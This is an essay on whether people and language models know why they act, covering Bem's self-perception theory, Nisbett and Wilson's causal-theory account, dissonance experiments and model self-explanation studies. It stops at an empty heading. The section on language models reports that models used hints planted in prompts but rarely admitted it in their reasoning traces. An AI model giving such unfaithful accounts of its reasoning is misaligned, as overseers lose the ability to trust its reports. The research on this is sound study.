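# Self-knowledge by self-interpretation in people and in language models

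## What it takes to show that someone knows why they acted

Self-interpretation is working out one's own attitudes or reasons from evidence, as one would work out somebody else's. It is usually contrasted with introspection, which is learning about one's own mental state or process without relying on evidence an outsider could also use. Since the 1960s, some psychologists and philosophers have argued that much of the way people explain themselves is self-interpretation, even though it usually feels like introspection to the person speaking. They include the psychologist Daryl Bem, then the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, and later the philosopher Peter Carruthers. Researchers now ask whether the same is true of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which also explain their answers fluently on request. The test for both people and models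 is to compare the accuracy of the self-report with that of the best outsider given the same evidence.

### Ways to arrive at the same answer

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a man who is asked why he enjoyed a party and answers, "I liked the people." They use this case to cast doubt on the idea that he looked inward at all. On their reading, he asks himself why people in general enjoy parties and comes up with the obvious answer. The only thing he does that a stranger could not is quickly check his memory to confirm that his worst enemies were not there.

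He might have introspected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), a process counts as introspection only if it yields judgments about mental events, works only on one's own mind, and concerns what is happening now or happened a moment ago. So if the friend asks the next morning, the man can at best remember something he introspected at the time. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can recognize without watching yourself eat. But hunger is a state, and the friend asked about a cause. The man may know for certain that he enjoyed the evening and have no special knowledge of what made it enjoyable. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have the first kind of knowledge but disputed the second.

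Or he could infer the answer from his own behavior. He recalls that he stayed until two, talked in the kitchen all night and never went near the food, and he concludes that the company must have been the reason. A guest who had watched him would conclude the same. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compare the difference to that between hearing a song in your head and working out that one must be playing because you have been humming it.

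A causal theory is a general belief about what sort of thing causes what sort of response. Using one requires even less of him, since it takes almost no facts about this man or this party. People usually share such theories with their whole culture, though they also pick them up from books. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, imagines someone who learns from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that people judge how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind. That reader can now correctly say "this is how I make such judgments" without ever having caught himself doing it.

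The man can also imagine the party again, this time with dull guests, and notice whether it still appeals to him. Philosophers call this simulation, and discussions of self-knowledge often leave it out. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a lost credit card. When someone asks what you would do, you imagine the loss and see what you decide, without consulting any psychological law. That example concerns prediction, but simulation can also help explain a past choice if you remove one ingredient at a time from the imagined scene. Because it uses the man's own tastes, it can succeed where a general theory fails. But he is still not observing what happened that night, and if the real cause was something he doesn't think to include, such as the temperature of the room, the simulation will miss it.

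All of these routes can produce the sentence "I liked the people", and we can't tell from the sentence which one did. Any of them can also produce confabulation, a sincere but false explanation made up to fit.

### Accuracy, advantage and source

It helps to ask separately whether someone's report of why they acted is accurate, whether it is more accurate than an outsider's, and, if it is, where the advantage comes from.

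Even showing that someone's explanation of an act is accurate is hard, because somebody has to find out independently what caused the act. Experimenters do this by changing a single factor and seeing whether the behavior changes, or by collecting many choices from one person and fitting a statistical model to them. Morris points out that it is much easier to show that a process occurs on average than to prove that it occurred in a given individual. An experiment might show that loud music spoils parties for most guests without showing whether it spoiled the party for a particular guest.

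Psychologists before 1977 tended to equate awareness with a correct verbal report. Nisbett and Wilson thought this far too generous, and proposed equating it instead with a report that "exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers" who have only a general description of the stimulus and the response. They had in mind cases like the stockbroker who says that she gives great weight to a company's earnings ratio. Her recommendations may match what she says, but she learned that rule in her training and could have recited it before she looked at a single stock, so her being right is evidence that she remembers the rule. To find out whether she knows anything more, one would have to measure how much better her report predicts the weights she actually uses than do the weights she would have named beforehand, or the ones she would attribute to another broker. Nisbett and Wilson called these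 comparisons causal theory controls, and complained that the studies of their day lacked them.

The second and third questions are easy to confuse, but philosophers separate them by distinguishing privileged access from peculiar access. In his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), Alex Byrne observes that people's beliefs about their own minds are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other minds, which he calls privileged access, and that people have a way of learning about their own minds that they cannot use on anyone else's, which he calls peculiar access. Neither entails the other. A person could have a method that only she can use and do badly with it, or she could use the ordinary method and do better than everyone else because she has more evidence. Research on language models mostly uses "privileged access" in a slightly different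 sense, to mean information about oneself that an outside observer with the same public evidence lacks. That sense is the most convenient for experiments because it makes clear what to compare.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, Ana makes 100 choices between pairs of flats and says after each one whether the rent or the location decided it. The experimenter can check her answer by changing the rent or the location and seeing whether her choice flips. Ana is right 80 times, while guessing between the two answers would make her right about 50 times.

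Ben now looks at the same pairs and at Ana's choices, and answers the same question about her. His score is the observer baseline. If he also scores 80, Ana is 30 points above chance but no better than Ben, so her accuracy gives no reason to think she has any information he lacks.

It does not show that she failed to introspect, either, because two people can reach the same score by different means. Comparing their mistakes can help show whether they did. If Ana's errors were independent of Ben's, both would be wrong on about 4 of the 100 pairs (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04) and both right on about 64, so they would give the same answer on about 68. If both simply applied the same theory of why people choose flats, they would make the same 20 mistakes and agree on all 100. Agreement close to 100 would therefore suggest a common method, and Nisbett and Wilson relied on this kind of resemblance as well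 as on equal accuracy. However, some pairs may mislead anybody, which would make the errors overlap even if the methods differed.

Suppose Ben gets only 50. The public evidence did not help him, and Ana scores 30 points higher. If Ben was trying, she has private information.

Ana may still not have introspected. Perhaps she once spent two years commuting ninety minutes each way, remembers how much she hated it, and infers whenever she turns down a distant flat that the location must have been the reason. Ben would have reasoned the same way had he known about the commute. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility about their own experiments, in which people explained their own choices more accurately than observers did. Those people might have drawn on memories of earlier choices, or on a personal theory such as being the sort of person who would hate a small home. Morris and colleagues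 think this is unlikely to be the full explanation. Nisbett and Wilson described similar cases. A man may know from experience that he loathes strangers who slap him on the back. An 18-year-old may correctly credit a loud band for her good evening, while a 40-year-old, asked how he would have liked the same party, says the band would have made it worse for him. They differ because they have different theories about loud music, and Nisbett and Wilson expected the gap mostly to close if someone asked the 40-year-old about the 18-year-old's evening instead of his own.

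The next step is to tell Ben about the commute. If his score rises to 80, memory explains all of Ana's advantage. If it rises only to 65, half of her advantage is still unexplained, and introspection becomes more likely as the cause. But Ana could also be making each choice again in her imagination, which Ben can't do because he doesn't have her tastes.

The result of the comparison therefore depends heavily on how motivated and well informed Ben is. Morris and colleagues paid their observers for accuracy, but not the people reporting on themselves, so that the self-reporters would not do better merely because the observers were bored. Morris would also give each observer the participant's full experience of the task, demographic details and even a video of the participant doing it. Nisbett and Wilson's criterion, as they worded it, requires much less of the observer, so failing it is more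 informative than passing it. If Ana's report is no more accurate than the guess of someone working from a general description, that is strong evidence that she doesn't know why she acted. A more accurate report may only reflect the fact that she saw the flats and Ben did not.

### Explanations from language models

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, most of it by people, by having it predict the next word or piece of a word and adjusting its internal numbers when it predicts badly. The model answers a prompt piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text so far, including what the model has already written. Many models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a user can also ask for an explanation afterwards. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) notes that both kinds of explanation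 can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Developers can later change a model's behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models often cannot explain their own computations until they have been fine-tuned to do so.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the answer, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader. In some older systems, an explanation could hardly be plausible without also being faithful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s. Rule-based programs like it could display the rule they had just executed, whereas a language model produces its answer through a long series of nonlinear calculations and has no such rule to display. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)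 describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Readers could not have learned from the other traces that a hint had played a part.

A language model is likely to explain itself as a typical person would, because it learned from text full of people giving reasons, in reviews, advice columns, exam answers and court judgments. Suppose a model compares two job applicants and favors whichever résumé comes first. Asked why it chose the first applicant, it will probably mention her experience, because that is what people write in answer to such questions. Hardly anyone writes "I picked her because she was at the top of the pile", even when it is true. The model thus learns people's theories about what causes their choices, including the causes those theories miss.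 Later training on human approval probably strengthens this tendency, since raters can judge whether an explanation sounds sensible but cannot see the computation behind the answer. The usual human explanation can still be accurate, as it would be if the model had chosen the applicant for her experience.

The natural outside observer for a language model is another language model. In the version of the observer criterion used in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model with privileged access to its own state should report on that state better than a second model given the same prompt and output. It is easier to give both models the same evidence than it is with Ana and Ben, because the second model can read every word the first one read.

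The rival routes remain possible. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices according to randomly drawn weights. Because the weights were random, human common sense could not reveal them, and reports from models without the fine-tuning correlated with the true weights at only .10 and −.01. But an accurate report from a fine-tuned model might still come from a fact about its own preferences that it stored during fine-tuning, much as Ana's might come from her memory of the commute. The paper also considers self-simulation, in which a model works out how it would answer a question and then reports the requested property of that answer. This gives the model information that an observer cannot recover from the prompt, without requiring the model to monitor its own processes.

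## Inferring one's attitudes from one's own behavior: Bem's self-perception theory

Daryl Bem developed a general theory of how people infer their attitudes from their own behavior. In his example, someone asks a man whether he likes brown bread, and the man answers that he guesses he does, since he is always eating it. His wife would give the same answer for him on the same evidence. Bem saw no need to assume that the man had a private source of knowledge that his wife lacked.

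Bem set out the theory in *Self-Perception* (1967), using the vocabulary of B. F. Skinner's behaviorism, and condensed it into two postulates in *Self-Perception Theory* (1972). The first is that people come to know their attitudes, emotions and other inner states partly by inferring them from their own behavior and the circumstances in which it occurs. The second is that, to the extent that a person's internal cues are weak, ambiguous or impossible to interpret, she is in the position of an outside observer and has to rely on the same outward signs.

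Bem's two postulates don't imply that a person with a raging toothache must notice that she is holding her jaw to know that she is in pain. Sivacek (1978), in *A Critical Appraisal of Self-Perception Theory*, attributes a stronger view to Bem, that people have no direct knowledge of their internal states and must infer them. The weaker view in the postulates is more believable but harder to refute, because a defender can always explain a failed prediction by supposing that the internal cues were strong. A fair test needs a separate measure of how clear the person's attitude was beforehand.

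### From the act to the attitude

Suppose a student spends her Saturdays at an animal shelter, and a friend asks whether she cares about animals. On Bem's account, she recalls that she went even though nobody paid her and no course required it. She judges that most people would not have gone under those circumstances, so she concludes that she must care about animals. If the shelter had paid her fifty dollars an hour, she could have concluded very little about her attitude from the fact that she went.

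This argument can be put in terms of probability, though Bem did not do so. Suppose half of all students care about animals, and 30 percent of those who care would do the work unpaid, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Then 91 percent of the unpaid workers care about animals (0.30 / 0.33). If high pay would attract 90 percent of those who care and 80 percent of those who don't, only 53 percent of the paid workers care (0.90 / 1.70), barely more than the 50 percent among all students.

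Bem tried to show that people take account of even trivial circumstances in this way. He trained people to answer questions truthfully when a light of one color was on and to lie when a light of another color was on. Then he told them to call various cartoons funny or unfunny under one light or the other. Their later ratings of the cartoons agreed more closely with what they had said under the truth light than under the lie light. They had learned to treat the truth light as a sign that their own words were believable, although it had nothing to do with the cartoons.

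The encyclopedia article *Self perception theory* describes a similar result for emotion. In an experiment by James Laird, people scored higher on elation while smiling and higher on aggression while frowning. Laird concluded that their expressions had helped produce their feelings.

### The one-dollar lie

Bem's main target was Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. Festinger thought that people who hold two beliefs that don't fit together are under pressure to change one of them. Festinger and Carlsmith tested this on 71 male students at Stanford in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with spools and emptying it, and another half hour repeatedly giving 48 square pegs a quarter turn.

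The experimenter then pretended that his usual assistant had not turned up. He offered some students one dollar, and others twenty, to be on call in future and to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. This participant was in fact a young woman working for the experimenters. A control group told no lie. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group a student was in asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting).

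Festinger and Carlsmith predicted that the students who were paid less would like the tasks more, though one might expect the reverse. They assumed that dissonance depends on the ratio D / (D + C), where D is the sum of the beliefs that clash with a given belief and C is the sum of those that fit it, each weighted by importance. Here, the belief "I said the tasks were fun" clashes with "They were boring" but fits "I got paid to say so." If the boredom has a weight of 4 and a dollar has a weight of 1, the ratio is 0.8. If twenty dollars has a weight of 12, the ratio falls to 0.25. A student who lied for a dollar is therefore under more pressure, which he can relieve by deciding that the tasks weren't so bad. The students who got a dollar did rate the tasks significantly higher than either of the other groups.

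Bem thought the students could have reached the same ratings without any pressure to be consistent. A student hears himself say that the tasks were fun. If he got twenty dollars for saying so, he disregards what he said, as anyone would. If he got one dollar, the money hardly explains why he said it, so he infers that he must have meant it to some degree.

### Outsiders in place of subjects

To support this, Bem devised an "interpersonal simulation," in which outsiders learn about a subject's situation and behavior and estimate the subject's attitude. If their estimates match the attitudes that real subjects report, then the public evidence is enough to produce those reports. Three groups of 25 students heard a tape about Bob Downing, a sophomore who had taken part in an experiment with two tasks. The tape described the tasks without evaluating them. One group estimated Bob's attitude at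 that point. The second group went on to hear that Bob had accepted one dollar to praise the tasks to the next participant, and the third heard that he had accepted twenty. Both groups then listened to the same recording of him praising the tasks.

| Condition | Average rating by Festinger and Carlsmith's students | Average estimate by Bem's listeners |
|---|---|---|
| No lie | −0.45 | −1.56 |
| Lie for $1 | +1.35 | +0.52 |
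| Lie for $20 | −0.05 | −1.96 |

Bem's listeners reproduced the main effect, rating Bob's enjoyment highest when he was paid a dollar. But in every condition their estimates were 0.8 to 1.9 points below the students' own ratings, perhaps because the students had turned the pegs themselves and could draw on some memory of how the hour had felt. Bem's theory allows for this, since he said that people infer their attitudes only partly from behavior.

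Bem's comparison is also looser than the one between Ana and Ben in the previous section. Ben had to say what decided each of Ana's choices, and the experimenter could check both of their answers. Bem compared group averages, so his listeners never had to tell a student who loved the tasks from one who hated them. He therefore did not measure whether the students knew more about their own feelings than a well-informed observer would. Nor do matching averages prove that students and listeners reached their answers by the same process, just as equal scores didn't prove this for Ana and Ben. The simulation established that inference from public evidence could produce the pattern, and Nisbett and Wilson later applied this style of argument to people's reasons rather than their attitudes.

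Russell Jones and colleagues (1968), in *Internal States or External Stimuli*, objected that Bem had not told his observers what the real subjects knew about their own attitudes before they complied. An observer who hears that Bob agreed to praise the tasks for a dollar may suppose that Bob liked them from the start, since a person who hated them would have refused. That is a sensible inference about a stranger, but a poor explanation of why the actual students changed their attitudes. When Jones and colleagues gave observers information about the subject's initial attitude, the observers no longer reproduced the dissonance pattern.

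Festinger and Carlsmith's records strengthen the objection. Only three of the 51 students who received an offer turned it down, and only one of those three had been offered one dollar. A listener who knew that nearly everyone agreed to lie for a dollar could have learned almost nothing about Bob from his agreement, though Bob's enthusiasm on the tape might still have swayed the listener. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that even when the facts are held constant, outsiders' conclusions in such a simulation depend on where the experimenter directs their attention.

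Bem replied that Jones and colleagues had given their observers too much information. Even if a subject had a clear opinion last week, an observer standing in for him shouldn't know it unless the subject has it in mind when he answers the final question. In *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena* (1970), Bem and Keith McConnell tested whether subjects remember their earlier attitudes.

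Researchers asked students how much control students should have over the courses a university offers. A week later, the students wrote essays against student control, some by choice and others because they were required to. Afterwards, some students stated their current attitude, while others tried to recall the answer they had given a week before. The students who had a choice moved toward the position in their essays, as in earlier dissonance experiments. Those who tried to recall their old attitudes made errors in the same direction and gave answers that closely resembled the new attitudes, apparently unaware that their views had changed.

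In this experiment, anyone with the questionnaire from the previous week knew a student's earlier attitude better than the student did. The result also supports Bem's defense of his simulation, because people who cannot recall an old opinion are not comparing it with what they just wrote. But the result is also compatible with Festinger's theory, since the students might have felt the conflict while writing and revised their memories of their earlier opinions to remove it.

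### Evidence of discomfort

The two theories predict that the same people will change their minds, so psychologists looked for a difference in how the change happens. Dissonance is supposed to be unpleasant, while Bem's inference involves no feeling. In *Dissonance and the Pill*, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper (1974) gave students a capsule of milk powder, supposedly to study a drug. They told some students that it would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and the rest that it had no side effects. The students then wrote in favor of a ban on inflammatory speakers on campus, although they opposed such a ban.

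Among the students who had a choice about writing, those who expected no side effects averaged about 9 on a 31-point scale of agreement with the ban. Those who expected to feel tense averaged about 3, and those who expected to feel relaxed about 13. Among students who had no choice, all three groups averaged between 3 and 5. Zanna and Cooper reasoned that writing the essay freely had made the students tense. A student who could blame the pill for his tension had no reason to change his opinion, while one who felt tense despite expecting the pill to relax him concluded that he was very upset. Bem's theory does not explain why the pill's expected side effects should matter.

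However, Zanna and Cooper's explanation assumes a good deal of self-interpretation. The students felt something, could not tell where it came from by attending to it, and inferred its source from what the experimenter had told them about the capsule. This is close to Bem's second postulate, applied to the source of a feeling instead of an opinion about campus speakers.

In *Dissonance and Self-Perception*, Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) proposed that dissonance theory and Bem's theory explain different cases. They had students mark which political positions they found acceptable, beyond the one closest to their own, and which they rejected. This provided the separate measure that the weak version of Bem's theory needs. Some students then wrote in support of a position they had marked as acceptable, others in support of one they had rejected. When students were free to choose whether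 to write, attitudes in both groups shifted toward the position they had defended. Encouraging some students to blame any discomfort on the small booth they sat in removed the shift among those who had defended a rejected position, but not among those who had defended an acceptable one.

The three concluded that dissonance explains how people respond to acts that conflict with their attitudes, and self-perception how they respond to acts only slightly more extreme than their attitudes. *Self perception theory* draws a similar boundary, assigning clear and important attitudes to dissonance and vague, less important ones to self-perception. By this division, dissonance explains the experiment Bem had set out to explain, since the peg-turners contradicted their own attitudes when they called a boring task fun. Bem's theory still applies to the many everyday questions on which people have only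 a loose opinion until somebody asks.

### The replication in 39 laboratories

Most of this evidence came from small groups. Croyle and Cooper's 1983 version of the essay experiment had ten students in each condition and found a difference of 2.4 standard deviations, far larger than is usual in social psychology. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated that experiment, with improvements, in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, recruiting 4,898 participants. In most laboratories, experimenters asked two groups of students to write arguments for raising tuition fees. They reminded one group that taking part was voluntary and simply told the other to begin. A third group, also reminded that taking part was voluntary, wrote about other policies.

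Students who received the reminder felt freer to decline (6.50 against 4.44 on a 9-point scale), but it made no difference to their attitudes. Support for higher fees rose by 1.00 point among students who wrote the arguments after receiving the reminder and by 0.97 among those who wrote them without it, compared with 0.47 among those who wrote about something else. Writing the arguments therefore shifted opinion by about half a point.

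Vaidis and colleagues present this mainly as a problem for dissonance theory, which had come to treat choice as essential, but it is also a problem for Bem. By his account, a student who writes an essay because the experimenter told her to should discount it as evidence of her attitude, just as Bob's listeners discounted a speech he was paid twenty dollars to give. The replication did not vary payment, so it did not test the one-dollar result. But Bem's theory treats lack of choice and high payment alike, as reasons to discount behavior, and participants in by far the largest experiment on the question gave no sign of discounting their essays when they had no choice.

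Three explanations of the remaining half point are still possible. Festinger's original idea was that inconsistency alone is enough. Students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments, in which case they were learning about tuition fees and not about themselves. The third explanation is self-perception, which Vaidis and colleagues consider contradicted because students who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those who wrote about other policies. This seems too quick. Among the students who freely wrote for higher fees, those who reported more discomfort ended up less favorable to the increase, and the statistical analysis did not support the idea that discomfort had produced the change. (Those most opposed may have felt worst and moved least, so discomfort could still have played a part.)

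The fairest defense of Bem is that tuition fees were the wrong topic for testing his theory. Students' initial attitudes averaged about 1.6 out of 9, so their internal cues were presumably neither weak nor ambiguous, and Fazio and his colleagues would have used dissonance theory to explain such a case. The replication therefore counts more against dissonance theory, because it tested a case that theory should explain.

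It also casts doubt on how the earlier experimenters got their results. Vaidis and colleagues kept participants who disobeyed the essay instructions in their main analysis, because excluding them tends to leave people who are more easily influenced. Festinger and Carlsmith had excluded participants, including two students in the one-dollar group who told the young woman that the experiment was really boring. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, a reply to commentators, describe undersized samples and a lack of open-science practices as pervasive in dissonance research.

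### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the essay experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, about the normal distribution. They then told it that the next task was unrelated and asked it to rate Putin on four questions, giving its true perceptions regardless of the essay. In the first study, of 150 conversations, ratings rose by about one standard deviation after a favorable essay and fell by about one after a hostile essay.

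A language model's output depends on all the text so far, so praise earlier in a conversation can make later praise more likely. To separate this effect from anything resembling human attitude change, Lehr and colleagues ran 900 further conversations. In half of them, they told the model that it could freely choose which kind of essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they told it which kind to write. Compared with the matching control, a favorable essay raised ratings by 0.95 standard deviations when they assigned it and by 1.24 when they offered a choice. A hostile essay lowered ratings by 0.81 when assigned and by 1.09 with a choice. The shift without a choice was therefore about three quarters as large as the shift with one.

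Lehr and colleagues find the remaining quarter remarkable. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate the essays and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a human sense of self, but deny that this implies consciousness or that the model feels dissonance.

Bem's theory would explain the result by saying that the model read its own essay, noted that nobody had forced it to write it, and inferred that it had a favorable attitude. This explanation is appealing because a model can use its earlier words in the same form in which an outsider would read them. A model may do this when it estimates its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But the ratings alone aren't enough to determine whether GPT-4o made an inference about itself or merely continued in a favorable tone. Offering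 a choice also changes the wording of the prompt, which can affect a model's answers for reasons unrelated to choice.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) report in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that an essay's slant affects GPT-4o's evaluations whether or not GPT-4o wrote it. If so, self-perception is not needed to explain the main effect, because someone else's essay is not evidence of one's own attitude. The paper also rejects treating the influence of the context window, the text available to the model, as one hypothesis among others, since any effect in a language model works through it. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny having treated the model as human and offer new data against the authorship finding.

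Calling the result humanlike is odd, because GPT-4o was sensitive to choice, as psychology textbooks say people are, but the thousands of students in the multi-laboratory replication were not. The model's training text very probably included many descriptions of dissonance experiments, so it may have reproduced the published finding instead of the human tendency behind it. The very large effects are also not comparable with those in people. Lehr and colleagues sampled one model many times, and repeated answers from one model are likely to vary less than answers from different people, which inflates any effect measured in standard deviations.

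The experiment also had no observer baseline. Claude judged the essays, but it was not asked to predict GPT-4o's ratings of Putin from the conversation, as Bem's listeners did for Bob. If Claude predicted the ratings well, the visible text would be enough to account for them. Even then, testing whether GPT-4o was drawing a conclusion about itself would require varying authorship and choice together. Under self-perception, an essay that the model freely wrote should move its ratings more than the same essay freely written by someone else.

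## Explaining oneself with shared theories of cause: Nisbett and Wilson's account

If you ask a man how he remembered his mother's maiden name, he will probably say that it just came to him. But if you ask why he took his job or dislikes his neighbor, he will have plenty to say. Nisbett and Wilson set out to explain this difference. Psychologists such as George Miller and Ulric Neisser had already suggested that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not of the thinking itself. However, their evidence came from perception and memory, where hardly anybody claims to observe the process. They had not shown that the same was true of judgments and choices, or explained how people can talk so readily about reasoning they cannot observe.

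Nisbett and Wilson answered that people explain their responses using causal theories. When asked how a stimulus affected their response, people judge how plausible it is that a stimulus of that type would cause a response of that type, rather than recalling the process that connected the two. They report an influence if it seems plausible and deny one if it doesn't. They could have made the same judgment before they encountered the stimulus. Even correct explanations come from these theories, which in those cases happen to match the actual cause.

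### Where causal theories come from

Nisbett and Wilson listed four sources of these causal theories. People learn some from their culture as explicit rules, so a driver can say that she stopped because the light changed. They pick up others from their culture without hearing them stated. Most people would say that a ballplayer who endorses an aftershave does it for the money, much as Bem's listeners reasoned about Bob Downing's twenty dollars. People may also notice that two things go together in their own lives. A golfer might say, for example, that he is always grouchy when he fails to break 100. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people learn less in this way than they think. They cited experiments by Loren and Jean Chapman in which people missed strong correlations they had no reason to expect and saw correlations they expected but that did not exist.

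When none of these sources helps, people can make up a theory on the spot by asking whether the stimulus and the response have similar associations. Because grimness goes with sadness, a reader might suppose that a grim passage made a story sadder. People who share a culture have many of the same associations, so they tend to make up the same theory.

Nisbett and Wilson compared this to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's representativeness heuristic. People who use the heuristic judge whether a man is likely to be a librarian by how well he matches their stereotype of librarians, and they ignore how few librarians there are. Similarly, people explaining themselves choose a cause that looks like the sort of thing that would produce the effect. Someone kept awake by an overheated bedroom may blame stress, because stress looks like a cause of insomnia and a hot room doesn't. The theory that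 stress causes insomnia may be good, since many people do lie awake because of it, but it is a mistake to apply it to this person.

### Causes that people missed

Nisbett had already seen this problem in his own laboratory. In a 1966 experiment, he and Stanley Schachter asked people to take electric shocks of increasing strength. Some of them first swallowed a placebo that would supposedly cause palpitations and trembling hands, which are common reactions to shock. They tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame their symptoms only on the shock. Nisbett and Schachter assumed that the first group had blamed the pill, but only three of the 12 people they interviewed said so. A typical answer was that the person had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, people typically said it was interesting and probably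 true of many others, but not of them. The hypothesis may be wrong, but the experiment still showed that the pill made a difference, which most people did not mention.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both at once, and asked people to tie them together. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. The person typically tied a weight to a cord and turned it into a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even when Maier pressed them, fewer than a third said that his hint had helped. He had shown some people a useless hint beforehand, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the other had played any part. This makes it doubtful that even the people who correctly named the real hint had observed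 its effect.

Nisbett and Wilson then ran a series of small studies on more ordinary judgments. In one, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the pairs doubled the rate of answers such as "Tide," from 10 to 20 percent. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs.

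When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced their answers. To test whether these students were aware of the influence or guessing, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported an influence by the number the pair had probably influenced. For example, if 20 of 100 students who learned the pair say "Tide," compared with 10 of 100 who didn't, the pair influenced about 10 students. Ratios close to 100 percent would have been a sign of awareness. The actual ratios varied by word, from 0 percent, where nobody reported an influence, to 244 percent, where more than twice as many students reported one as the pair had probably affected.

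Another study took place in a shop, where 52 passersby said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. The pairs were identical, so differences in knit or sheerness could not explain the preference. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people might have looked at the stockings from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen more of them, as shoppers do. If so, people were influenced by the order in which they examined the stockings rather than by position itself, and those who denied that position mattered were not entirely wrong.

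### Causes that people imagined

In some of the studies, people made the opposite error and reported an influence that the experimenters could not detect. In one, 152 students read a selection from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown while washing her. Some students read the whole selection. Others read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby herself, or both. Removing a description changed the average rating of emotional impact by less than 0.10 on a 7-point scale. But 86 percent of the students who read about the crib said the description had increased the impact.

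Nisbett and Wilson treat the 86 percent as mistaken. They are probably right about the ratings, but less certainly right about what the students felt while reading. A student might have felt a pang at the crib that the drowning overwhelmed before she gave her rating. Her report would then have been true of that moment, though not of the story's overall impact. A study of this size could also have missed a small effect.

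A second study had students watch a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall, while the picture was out of focus, or with no distraction. Neither distraction lowered their ratings of the film, yet 55 percent of those who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27 percent of those who saw the out-of-focus picture said the same about the poor focus. Nisbett and Wilson considered the answers about focus the only reasonably accurate ones in all their demonstrations.

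In the most striking demonstration, people seemed to reverse cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian teacher. In one he was friendly and enthusiastic. In the other he was cold, and explained that he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. On an 8-point scale, students' liking for him averaged 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His accent appealed to about half of the first group and to very few of the second. Another 34 students watched the tapes without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms about equally in both, so what he said must have caused the difference on those two points. (A silent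 tape could not show whether his accent had changed.)

The experimenters asked some of the original students whether their liking for the teacher had affected their ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent, and most said no. They asked others whether these traits had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold interview said that the traits had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that these students' dislike of the teacher had instead lowered their ratings of the traits. But they allowed that if the man really was unattractive, the students who disliked him could have been partly right about why, and the mistaken ones would be those who saw the warm interview and thought that his looks and accent had made no difference.

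### What the demonstrations leave open

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but they had little success in choosing them. Most of the stimuli they expected to affect people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did affect people. Their predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

They also conceded that a stimulus may have been necessary for a response but not sufficient. If a word pair raises the rate of "Tide" answers from 10 to 20 percent, half of the students who give that answer would have given it anyway. The other half needed the pair, but they also had to know the brand, perhaps because their mothers used it. A student who mentions her mother is then naming a real cause but omitting the word pair. She may even be right that her mother's use of Tide was the more important cause.

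People may also have said what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear, especially when he apologized for the noise and then asked whether it had affected them. Others may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. Nisbett and Wilson raised this possibility about the shoppers, who tended to glance at the interviewer with some worry when asked about position.

Nisbett and Wilson studied the ordinary case, in which someone asks for an explanation seconds or minutes after the event. They did not claim to have shown that people could never report their mental processes accurately. Testing that might require interrupting a process while it was happening, warning people in advance to pay attention to it, or coaching them in introspection.

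### Outsiders who made the same mistakes

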